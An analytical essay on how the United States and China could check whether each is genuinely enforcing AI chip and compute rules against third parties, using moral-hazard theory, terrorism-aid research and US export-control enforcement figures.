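# How a state could verify that its partner is enforcing AI rules against others

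## Two different promises: limiting oneself and policing others

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) can require a government to limit its own AI development and to stop other people from building systems the agreement forbids. Researchers have worked out many ways for one government to check that another is staying within its own limits, but they have written much less about how to check that it is policing everyone else.

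Suppose that the United States and China have made both promises to each other, and that the operator of a data centre in a third country then uses smuggled chips to train a model the agreement bans. A trading company bought the chips legally in the United States, declared an innocent use, and shipped them to the operator through a Chinese port. When both governments find out, American officials want to know whether Chinese customs officers missed the chips or let them through, and Chinese officials want to know why the American licensing office never visited the buyer. Each government has an explanation ready, such as forged papers, a shortage of staff or a tip that came too late. These explanations may all be true, but a government that had decided not to look would give the same ones.

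Each side here wants to judge the other's *enforcement effort*, meaning the resources, attention and political will that a state spends on stopping others from breaking the rules. *Restraint* means a state's compliance with limits on its own AI development and computing use. Both governments in this example may have complied perfectly with those limits. The two are *co-enforcers*, states that have agreed to police third parties jointly. A *third party* is any firm, state or group outside the co-enforcers' governments whose AI work the rules forbid or limit, so a private cloud company in Shanghai or a chip distributor in California counts as one. A co-enforcer is *shirking* when it deliberately enforces less than it promised while appearing to comply.

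A promise not to train very large models concerns particular chips in particular buildings, so an inspector who gets inside can count the chips and investigate how they have been used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one method. A data centre keeps a register of its chips' activity, the other side tests whether the register is accurate, and the two then work out whether enough unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be hard against a well-resourced state, but chip use can at least be measured. A promise to police others is a promise of effort, which has no comparable record. A violation by a third party does not prove that the partner broke its promise, since police who try hard still miss crimes. If a year passes without reported violations, the partner may have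 enforced the rules well, or perhaps nobody was looking.

Three enforcement tasks make up most of what a co-enforcer would promise:

- *Interdicting chips* means stopping them before they reach a forbidden user or place. Officials license sales, search cargo and carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer declared and used as the buyer declared. The usual thing to prevent is *diversion*, the movement of legally sold chips to a forbidden user or place.
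- *Shutting off cloud access* means making the companies that rent out computing power refuse or drop a customer. Here the state has to lean on firms that lose revenue by obeying.
- *Prosecuting violators* means investigating the people and companies behind a breach and bringing them to court.

The example is realistic. American authorities accuse a Singaporean firm of helping to divert restricted Nvidia chips to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). The newspaper also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for months for a rule against such workarounds, but President Trump's courtship of Xi Jinping and a group of sceptical advisers slowed him down. In November 2026 Bessent publicly faulted the Commerce Department for not putting the company, Megaspeed International, on a trade blacklist, according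 to a Bloomberg report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He later played the disagreement down. Still, a member of the American cabinet had doubts about how hard his own government was trying, and a foreign government would have to judge this from outside.

### Why the rules would govern chips

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors designed to do many of an AI model's calculations at once. Developers need thousands of them to train a leading model. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and researchers often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one equals the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

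*Compute* is the processing power used to train or run AI systems. Researchers measure it either as a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) or as a speed (FLOP per second). Many proposals for an AI agreement rely on a compute threshold, a quantity above which a violation becomes possible. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, four of which specify a ceiling for a training run. These ceilings differ by up to a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A lower threshold makes enforcement more expensive because more actors are able to break the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten expect thresholds to fall over time as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. A co-enforcer that polices others adequately in the first year of an agreement would therefore have to do more each year to remain adequate.

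Cloud rental lets a customer use chips in somebody else's data centre over the internet, even from another continent. So even if a government blocks every shipment of chips to a country, developers there can still rent chips located elsewhere. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the US Commerce Department tried to close this gap on 16 November 2026 with a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries.

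Export controls are laws that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad unless the government grants a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence in November 2026 was the H200, according to Bessent's remarks in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These controls exist largely to keep the best chips away from China. To police third parties jointly, the United States and China would have to find a way to work together on export controls that the United States now uses against China.

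Chips are the usual point of control because they are physical objects and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten list the bottlenecks. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only makers of high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Algorithms have no such bottleneck because anyone can copy them. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the data centres may be hard to find and developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites.

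The concentration of chip production helps most before chips leave the factory. After that, control depends on distributors, customs officers, cloud companies and courts in many countries, and a government's willingness to act begins to matter.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No agreement exists to police third parties. By December 2026 the two governments had promised to talk about AI and warn each other about accidents.

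Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his proposal left out chip export controls. Xi visited Washington the same week, and the White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes a fact sheet that gives the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The two countries also agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) compares the American text with the version from China's State Council, which is nearly the same but uses "AI" instead of "super intelligence". Such a channel might carry a message about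 the data centre in the example, but neither version requires the recipient to act on it.

Bessent described the dialogue's aims more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he spoke of rapid warnings about serious incidents, ways to assess advanced models before deployment, and human oversight. All concern the models that American and Chinese developers build. A week later, it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

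Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more on AI's safety risks and to keep the technology under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The next day in Washington, he said that the two countries could set up safeguards together, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

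The most definite result from Shenzhen came from Bessent, who told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding is a promise of restraint, since it covers what each government does with its own forces.

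Drug control is a useful comparison because China has acted there against private offenders at American request. According to a White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), Chinese authorities used information from US law enforcement to arrest 21 Chinese citizens in August 2026 for making and distributing chemicals that illicit drug producers in North America use. One operation does not establish how hard China tries in general, but American officials could compare the arrests with the information they had supplied. The published AI terms, by contrast, name no suspects to pursue, shipments to seize or customers to cut off.

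The two governments are still opponents on chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the November rule on remote access, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Follow-up talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November dealt with farm trade, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). By December, neither government had published a commitment to interdict chips, shut off cloud customers or prosecute anyone on the other's behalf.

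### What the research leaves open

The literature on verifying AI agreements is detailed, and much of it would be useful to co-enforcers, but it mainly concerns whether a state is hiding something of its own. Scher and Thiergart say their work can be read as an answer to how Washington and Beijing would check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. They examine three goals: locating AI compute, confirming that known compute is not running a large training job, and confirming that a model under evaluation is the real one. The adversary they consider is a well-resourced state that cheats. They set enforcement aside and assume that governments have substantial political will. That assumption is reasonable for their purpose, but a co-enforcer cannot make it, because its partner's political will is part of what it needs to check.

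Verifying a state's own restraint also depends in part on policing others. Inspectors can count the chips in declared data centres, but Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the count is reliable only if somebody also prevents chip smuggling. The verifying state may be unable to see that policing.

Koopmanschap and Barten list as a limitation that their paper does not cover how the United States and China would each verify that the other's domestic enforcement "is executed correctly". They divide the work of an agreement into preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that escaped it, and they ask whether each task remains technically feasible as the compute threshold falls. They assume that governments carry out the measures successfully, and they leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles.

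Koopmanschap and Barten's inventory of existing proposals also shows more attention to checking a state's own compliance than to checking whether it polices others. Seven of the eight sources include on-site inspectors at monitored facilities. Two include a way to detect illegal chip trade, two would make compute providers check who their customers are, and one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement. The inventory has no category for prosecution. The imbalance is partly due to the paper's scope, which deliberately excludes the institutions that would punish violations. Even where a proposal calls for a smuggling crackdown, the co-enforcer still needs a way to tell whether its partner is carrying it out.

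Separate bodies of research, most of them older than the debate about AI, suggest five answers to whether a state can verify that its partner is enforcing AI rules against others. No organised group defends any of these answers. Their value depends most on whether an outsider can tell deliberate neglect from an inability to enforce the rules.

- Effort stays hidden, because a government that shirks can stage or explain away most of what an outsider sees.
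- Official records reveal effort well enough, since budgets, staff numbers, seizures and prosecutions can serve as *proxy indicators*, observable things from which to infer effort that nobody can observe directly.
- Results are a sufficient test, so a co-enforcer can ask how much forbidden computing goes on and leave its partner's intentions alone.
- Hardware makes effort matter less, because chips that report their location or limit their own use would take over some of the work of customs officers and police.
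- Joint procedures can produce the missing evidence, if the two states investigate cases together, test each other's enforcement by agreed methods and attach penalties to neglect.

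## The case that effort cannot be observed

Economists have studied a problem like the co-enforcers' since about 1970, under the names *hidden action* and *moral hazard*. A *principal* relies on work that an *agent* does out of sight. The principal sees the result, but it depends partly on luck, so she cannot tell from a bad result whether the agent worked badly. For example, an insurer who receives a burglary claim cannot tell whether the customer locked the door. Each co-enforcer is a principal when it judges its partner's policing and an agent when it does its own.

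### What an outcome reveals about effort

The economist Bengt Holmström formalized the problem in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). In his model, the agent chooses an action that is burdensome to him, and the outcome depends on both that action and chance. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the simplest version as x = e + ε, where x is the outcome, e is effort and ε is everything the agent does not control. The principal observes x but not e. If luck can add or subtract up to 3, an outcome of 4 could come from an effort of 5 with slightly bad luck or an effort of 2 with good luck.

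If the principal could see the agent's effort e, she could demand the right amount and penalise anything less. Because she sees only the outcome x, she has to consider the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much likelier that outcome is when the agent works hard than when he slacks. A ratio above 1 is evidence of hard work, and a ratio below 1 is evidence of slacking. Holmström shows that the best contract gives larger bonuses or penalties when the evidence is stronger, as if the principal were inferring effort from the outcome.

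In one special case, a bad outcome proves slacking. Suppose luck can only add between 0 and 1 to the result of an agent's effort. An agent who puts in an effort of 5 will then always produce at least 5, so an outcome of 4.9 proves that he did less. The principal can threaten a severe penalty for anything below 5, and an agent who does his job will never incur it. In the general model, hard work and slacking can lead to the same outcomes, so the principal can never infer effort perfectly from the outcome.

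If inspectors find a secret training cluster that a government has built, the find is close to proof that the government broke its commitment to restraint, because they would almost certainly never find one if it had built none. Smuggling by others is weaker evidence that a government isn't trying to enforce the rules, since even a government that polices diligently will miss some smugglers.

Holmström's remedy is also harder for governments to use than for employers. His lecture points out that the principal infers nothing about effort from the outcome, because she already knows that the contract made hard work the agent's best choice. Such a contract requires the two sides to agree on how likely each outcome is at each level of effort, and somebody to enforce the payments. Washington and Beijing have no such agreed estimates for chip smuggling, and no court could make one pay the other.

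Holmström also proves in the 1979 paper that any additional signal is valuable, however noisy, if it costs nothing to obtain and gives the principal information about the agent's action that the outcome did not. For example, if a machine breaks down and both sides can find out whether the failed part was one that the repairman looks after, they can write a better contract. A co-enforcer could likewise ask whether a smuggler got through because his papers were convincing or because nobody checked them. So outsiders can learn something about effort, although the proof does not show how much any particular signal is worth.

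The co-enforcer would often have to get such signals from its partner, which has a reason to be selective. Holmström had a similar problem in his first job, collecting factory data for a planning model at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. He recalls that the people supplying the data wanted to know which numbers would win resources for their own factory. A customs service that hands its files to a rival government would have at least as much reason to consider which numbers make it look diligent.

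### The two checks compared

| | Restraint | Enforcement effort |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must establish | Whether a forbidden thing exists, such as a secret training cluster | How hard the partner is trying |
| Where the evidence is | Declared data centres, plus a search for undeclared ones | Licensing offices, customs, police, prosecutors, courts and cloud companies |
| Who commits the violation | The partner | Somebody else |
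| What counts as compliance | A limit written into the agreement | No agreed level |

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, sets numerical limits on AI development but describes enforcement against outside countries in general terms. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also ban any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. For countries outside the agreement, they call for export controls and "strong counterproliferation efforts" to uphold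 them.

An inspector can check a limit of 16 by counting, but a requirement for "strong" efforts doesn't specify a number. To judge whether a partner's efforts were strong, a government would need to know how many shipments a diligent state of that size would search, how many buyers it would visit and how many cases it would bring to court. Neither government has policed AI chips on the other's behalf, so there is no past practice to compare against. The partner can also say, often truthfully, that its police have to deal with murders and drug gangs.

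The methods for checking restraint mostly depend on the chips themselves. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into two parts. The verifier has to confirm that declared uses of large amounts of compute follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. They describe six largely independent sources of assurance:

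- security features inside AI chips,
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips,
- sensors that measure things such as a data centre's power use,
- whistleblower programmes,
- interviews with staff, and
- national intelligence.

Baker and colleagues think that each of these methods could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, although engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technical ones. The technical methods produce measurements that the verifier can compare with the partner's declarations, but they cannot measure how carefully a licensing officer reads an application.

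Methods that rely on people would be more useful for judging effort. If a government ordered customs to let a shipment through, an officer might report the order or an intelligence service might intercept it, and it would be as strong evidence of a violation as a secret cluster. But according to Baker and colleagues, the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A secret training run needs engineers and technicians, many of whom would know something was wrong. A government can shirk with far fewer accomplices by leaving posts vacant or giving investigators other priorities. Most of the staff would then see no wrongdoing to report.

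A refusal to cooperate is also easier to interpret when a state is checking its partner's own restraint than when it is checking the partner's enforcement against others. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a breach of procedure in itself. Refusing to let inspectors into a declared data centre is suspicious, even allowing for a government's wish to protect secrets, whereas a government that withholds a criminal file may be protecting an informant or a trial in progress.

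A verifier that finds a secret cluster built by the partner's government knows the partner broke its promise, but if a smuggler built the cluster, the verifier still has to judge whether a more diligent partner would have stopped him. The verifier may itself have missed the shipment, since both states police the same trade.

### An example with numbers

Some invented numbers make it easier to see how much difference this makes. A government begins 80% confident that its partner is keeping both promises. In any year, a secret training cluster turns up with probability 1% if the partner is honest, which allows for a mistaken report or for a military unit that deceived its own leaders. If the partner is cheating, the probability is 50%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the government's confidence after one find:

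(0.8 × 0.01) ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.07

Its confidence falls from 80% to about 7%.

The other kind of bad news is a leak, meaning that a third party obtains forbidden computing power that the partner had promised to keep from it. This happens in a given year with probability 30% if the partner is diligent and 60% if it shirks. After one year with a leak, the government's confidence is:

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.67

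| Evidence | Confidence in the partner |
|---|---|
| None yet | 80% |
| One secret cluster | 7% |
| A leak in one year | 67% |
| Leaks in two successive years | 50% |
| Leaks in three successive years | 33% |
| Leaks in six successive years | 6% |

The likelihood ratio explains the gap. A secret cluster is 50 times as likely if the partner cheats as if it is honest, but a leak is only twice as likely if the partner shirks. Six straight years with leaks have about the same effect as finding one secret cluster, but even a shirking partner would rarely produce such a run. It would have some quiet years by luck, and each would restore some confidence. One leak followed by one quiet year leaves the government 78% confident, almost where it began. Over 20 years, a shirking partner would have 12 years with leaks and 8 quiet years on average, and the government's confidence would fall to about 8%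 only at the end of that period.

When nothing goes wrong, however, these numbers make the two checks about equally reassuring. A year in which no secret cluster turns up raises the government's confidence to 89%, and a year without a leak raises it to 88%.

The example depends heavily on how much diligence reduces leaks. If a diligent partner had a leak in only 10% of years and a shirking one had leaks in 60%, a single leak would cut the government's confidence to 40%, and three in a row would cut it to 2%. The argument that effort stays hidden is therefore strongest when smuggling is hard to stop, because diligent and negligent states then have similar records. Nobody has measured these probabilities, because no such agreement exists. The two governments would probably disagree about any estimates, and the accused partner would argue that even diligent states have leaks in most years.

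The example also treats each year as independent and otherwise alike. In practice, a smuggler who finds a badly guarded port may use it for three years, so one piece of bad luck could look like three. Holmström remarks that slacking becomes easier to detect when the same situation repeats, since luck tends to even out. But the co-enforcers' task would change, because training would become more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of improvement of a factor of three each year. At that rate, a dangerous training run that took 9,000 chips in the first year of an agreement would take 1,000 of the same chips in the third. A partner with more leaks by then could truthfully say that its job had become harder.

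### Why a partner might shirk

Hidden effort is a problem only if the agent would rather not make the effort. The clearest account of why a government might go easy on people it has promised to fight comes from research on terrorism. *Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* (2011), by the political scientist Navin Bapat, uses game theory to explain why the United States keeps giving military aid to states with terrorist groups on their territory, even though the aid has a poor record.

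In Bapat's account, the United States pays a host state to disarm a terrorist group. The host receives aid only while the terrorist campaign continues, and can either fight the group or negotiate with it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the aid is worth 10 a year to the host's rulers and the terrorists do them 6 a year in harm. Defeating the group would spare the rulers the 6 but lose them the 10, so they are better off fighting just hard enough to keep the aid coming. Bapat concludes that the host has little incentive to speed up the group's defeat.

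The United States keeps paying because the aid helps to keep the terrorist group out of government, even though it does not disarm the group. A host that profits from an unfinished war has less reason to make peace, and a settlement could bring the terrorists into power or upset arrangements that suit the United States. Bapat tested these predictions on terrorism data from 1997 to 2006 and found support for them.

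In *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket*, Andrew Boutton, another political scientist, describes how this may have worked in Yemen. According to Boutton, President Ali Abdullah Saleh probably learned from American aid cuts after 2005 that without al-Qaeda, Yemen was just another poor country. Mysterious prison escapes and amnesties for al-Qaeda leaders followed, which Boutton sees partly as ways to get more aid. A Yemeni official said of the group's attempts to bomb American airliners in 2009 and 2010, "In retrospect, the planned attacks were a blessing for us."

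Boutton's statistical work suggests that this motive is not universal. He finds that American security aid is associated with significant increases in anti-American terrorism when the recipient has a foreign rival or is a personal dictatorship. Democratic Indonesia, by contrast, received American help after the Bali bombing of 2002 and virtually eliminated the transnational threat from its territory. However, Boutton and David Carter also found that the United States sends more aid to countries where terrorists attack American interests, so causation could run in either direction.

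Boutton suggests making aid conditional on the effort a government makes, not on how much terrorism it faces. That would remove the reward for keeping a threat alive, but the donor would have to observe effort, and Boutton acknowledges that donors find compliance difficult to monitor. For example, a jailbreak in Yemen might have been a favour to al-Qaeda or the result of a badly run prison.

The comparison with two co-enforcers is imperfect. Neither the United States nor China would be paying the other to police AI, so neither would lose income when the smuggling stopped. A similar incentive could arise only if the agreement rewarded a partner while the threat lasted, for example with access to better chips. Both governments would also have reason to fear the systems they had agreed to prevent. Scher and colleagues argue that anyone who built superintelligence would endanger everyone, and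 a government that believed this would want its own police to succeed.

Equals are tempted instead to let the other side do the work. The economists Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2020), in *Counterterrorism Policy*, model a rich country and a poorer one that both suffer from a terrorist group based in the poorer one. Each chooses how much to spend on fighting the group, and either country's spending protects both. In the basic version, the rich country wants a certain total amount of effort and does not care who supplies it, so it cuts its own effort by one unit for every unit the poorer country adds. The poorer country cuts back less when its partner does more, because fighting the group also makes its own regime more stable.

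A chip seizure would likewise protect both co-enforcers while burdening only one, so each would be tempted to do less when it saw the other doing more. Like the poorer country in the model, each would also have private reasons to pursue some offenders and not others. The United States already wants to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, so it would probably police leaks to them with some energy. China would gain if leaked chips reached its own companies, which gives it a stronger motive to look away than Bapat's host has, since the host benefits from the threat only through the aid it brings.

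Bapat's explanation of why the donor keeps paying may apply to equal partners after all. A government might suspect its partner of shirking enforcement but stay in the agreement because it values the partner's own restraint more than its help in policing others. The partner could realize this and shirk with less fear of the consequences.

### Restraint is hard to verify too

A sceptic could reply that this argument overstates how well restraint can be verified, since a state may succeed in hiding a secret cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only in demanding conditions, because large runs need a lot of hands-on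 maintenance. Data centres in mines would be much easier to maintain, and the builders could disguise the construction as mining. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips if the agreement relies on voluntary declarations.

The sceptic is right that a verifier may learn little from finding nothing. If inspectors had only a 10% chance each year of finding a cheating partner's cluster, a year without a find would raise the government's confidence in its partner from 80% to just 81%. A year without a leak would then be more reassuring than a year without a find.

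Even with inspectors this weak, a find would still cut the government's confidence to 29%, compared with 67% after a leak. This difference also affects how a partner behaves. A government that hides a cluster for five years, with a 10% risk of discovery each year, has about a 41% chance of being caught, which could end the agreement at once. A government that shirks only makes its partner gradually more suspicious, and it can contest every case along the way.

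The contrast is less clear for some promises of restraint. Some proposals would also forbid research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check such a ban, some aimed at covert projects. An inspector who finds a researcher's notes on a new training method may have to argue about whether the work was forbidden, which is harder than counting chips in a warehouse.

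Finding a cluster may also not show whether a state cheated if nobody can establish who controlled it. Inspectors might find thousands of undeclared chips in a Chinese or American warehouse, and the government might say that a private company had put them there. The verifier would then have to decide whether the government ran the site, tolerated it or failed to notice it. A state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to use a private company, because its partner would again have to judge how much effort the state had put into enforcement.

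## What budgets, seizures and prosecutions reveal

A government can read its partner's budget, count its inspectors and follow its trials even if it cannot watch its customs officers at work. Holmström proved that any informative signal has value, which is a reason to collect these records, and most governments already produce them for their own purposes. Stopping chip smuggling requires money, inspectors and prosecutions, and a shirking state would find it expensive to fake all of them for years.

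The records cover three stages of enforcement. Inputs are the money and people that a government assigns to the job. Activity is what those people do, such as inspecting warehouses or opening investigations. Output is the result, such as seizures, charges, convictions and fines. A government controls its inputs almost entirely, so they are fair evidence of its intentions, but they don't show whether inspectors are doing their jobs. Output is closer to what the partner wants, but it also depends on how many smugglers there are and how well they avoid detection.

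The United States publishes enough about its export controls to show how much a careful foreign reader could learn about their enforcement. Much of that enforcement is directed against China, so the figures cannot show how hard Washington would work on Beijing's behalf.

### Interdicting chips

BIS's enforcement unit had $87 million in fiscal year 2025, according to its head's congressional testimony, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026). In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, put the unit's 2026 budget at $122 million, with 299 positions, and asked Congress for $301 million and 669 positions in 2027. The budget therefore rose 40% in a year, and the administration wanted to more than double it. But the president had asked for a 123% rise in 2026, and Congress granted about a third of that. A Chinese reader would have to judge whether the smaller increase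 reflected American reluctance to enforce the rules or only Congress's thrift.

Staff figures need similar care, because a funded position may be empty. Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to BIS that the Commerce Department as a whole had lost about 20% of its staff, and asked how many people had left BIS itself. Published accounts also differ on the 1,077 positions mentioned in BIS's request for 2027. Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* describes them as an addition, while Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* gives 1,077 as the number sought. The figure is almost certainly the total, since Kessler's figures imply only about 400 new posts.

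Which unit gets the staff also matters. Congress's auditor, GAO, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024. Enforcement grew by 76 positions to 247, while the licensing unit grew by one to 218, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025).

BIS had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and Kessler counted 25 enforcement officials overseas a year later. For chips, their location matters more than their number. Southeast Asia is central to chip smuggling, but a single officer covered both it and Australia, according to Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* also counts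 one officer for Southeast Asia. Both figures probably predate the recent expansion, and Kessler gave no regional breakdown.

The main activity to count is the end-use check. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 of these in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped, so they could uncover diversion but seldom prevent it. Officers posted abroad made about 88% of the checks. If there were 12 of them all year, each made an average of about 135 checks, or more than one every two working days, which left little time to inspect a data centre.

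Checks after shipment covered less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong, according to the department's inspector general (Commerce Department OIG, 2026). A low rate does not prove neglect. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) considers on-site inspections effective but so laborious that they suit only high-risk exports. It therefore matters whether officials choose the right shipments. The inspector general examined this for the controls on Russia and Belarus in *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). According to the inspector general's *Report Highlights*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had weaknesses in how it picked high-risk shipments, recorded and rated the results, and completed action against possible violators. On China and Hong Kong, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's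 Enforcement Efforts* (Commerce Department OIG, 2026) concluded that BIS had not taken adequate action to enforce its controls.

A completed check can also be worthless, because an inspector fooled by fake servers still adds one check to the annual total. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men over a scheme in which a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the men had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on to China, and staged thousands of non-working replicas in their place. Before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras allegedly filmed one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the replicas.

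A slow licensing office may be scrutinizing applications closely or failing to get through them. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025. Its annual report compares this with 60 days in 2024, while Warren compares it with 38 days in 2023 and blames dysfunction. BIS says it has ended the previous administration's habit of approving applications automatically, and that in the last three quarters of 2025 it granted only 16 new licences to companies on the Entity List, the American blacklist of foreign firms.

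### What a seizure count leaves out

BIS also reported 705 detentions of goods and 232 seizures in fiscal year 2025. These totals cover all the goods BIS controls, so they don't show how many involved AI chips. Even a separate count for chips would be hard to interpret.

The number of chip seizures a government reports depends on both how many shipments smugglers attempt and what share of them customs intercepts, so an outsider can't work out that share from the number of seizures alone. Suppose a government reports 100 seizures in a year. Customs stopped half the shipments if smugglers attempted 200, but only a twentieth if they attempted 2,000.

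If the count falls to 60 the following year, either deterrence or neglect could be the cause. Customs may still be stopping half of all attempts, with smugglers so discouraged that they made only 120. Or smugglers may have made 200 attempts again, and customs, searching less carefully, caught 30% of them.

The count becomes still less useful if smugglers respond to the risk of capture. Suppose they would make 400 attempts if nobody checked, and that each rise of ten percentage points in the share intercepted puts off 40 of those attempts. These invented figures give the following results:

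| Share intercepted | Attempts | Seizures | Shipments that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 320 | 64 | 256 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | 80 | 64 | 16 |

A lax government that intercepts 20% of 320 shipments and a strict one that intercepts 80% of 80 shipments both report 64 seizures, although the lax one lets through 16 times as many shipments. If a government raised its interception rate from 50% to 80% and smugglers attempted fewer shipments as a result, its seizures could fall by a third, and a partner judging it by seizures would think its enforcement had worsened.

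To interpret a seizure count, a verifier needs an independent figure, such as an estimate of how many smuggled chips reached their buyers. Customs could also open a random sample of shipments. If 5 out of 1,000 held contraband, roughly 0.5% of all shipments do, and that estimate doesn't depend on how well officers choose their usual targets. With so few finds, though, the true share could easily be half or double that. Smuggled AI chips are probably much rarer than this among ordinary cargo, so the sample would have to be very large or limited to shipments of computer equipment.

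### Shutting off cloud access

For most of 2026 there was little American enforcement against cloud customers to measure, because American providers had no general duty to cut off Chinese customers who used advanced chips through the cloud. In a report that spring, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called restrictions on such access "non-existent". A count of zero enforcement actions would have reflected the law, so Beijing could not have used it to judge how diligent American officials were. The November 2026 rule on remote access could give officials something to enforce.

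Co-enforcers could in principle measure the same three stages for cloud services as for chips. The inputs would be the officials who supervise cloud providers, and the activity would be their audits of how providers identify customers. The output would be refused applications, closed accounts and fines for providers that ignored violations. But most of the evidence would be in private companies' confidential records, which the companies would have commercial reasons not to share.

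Closed accounts are also a poor measure because a customer can return under another name. The committee cites a disclosure by Anthropic, an American AI developer, that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract capabilities from its models. Those developers wanted the models' answers rather than computing power, but people who rent chips can use false identities too. A provider that closed all of those accounts could report about 24,000 closures after acting against only three customers, all of whom might already have new accounts.

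### Prosecuting violators

Investigations are mostly secret until prosecutors bring charges, so an outsider learns little about them before then. Kessler told Congress that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. That is probably true, but he was also asking for money, which gave him a reason to emphasize the workload.

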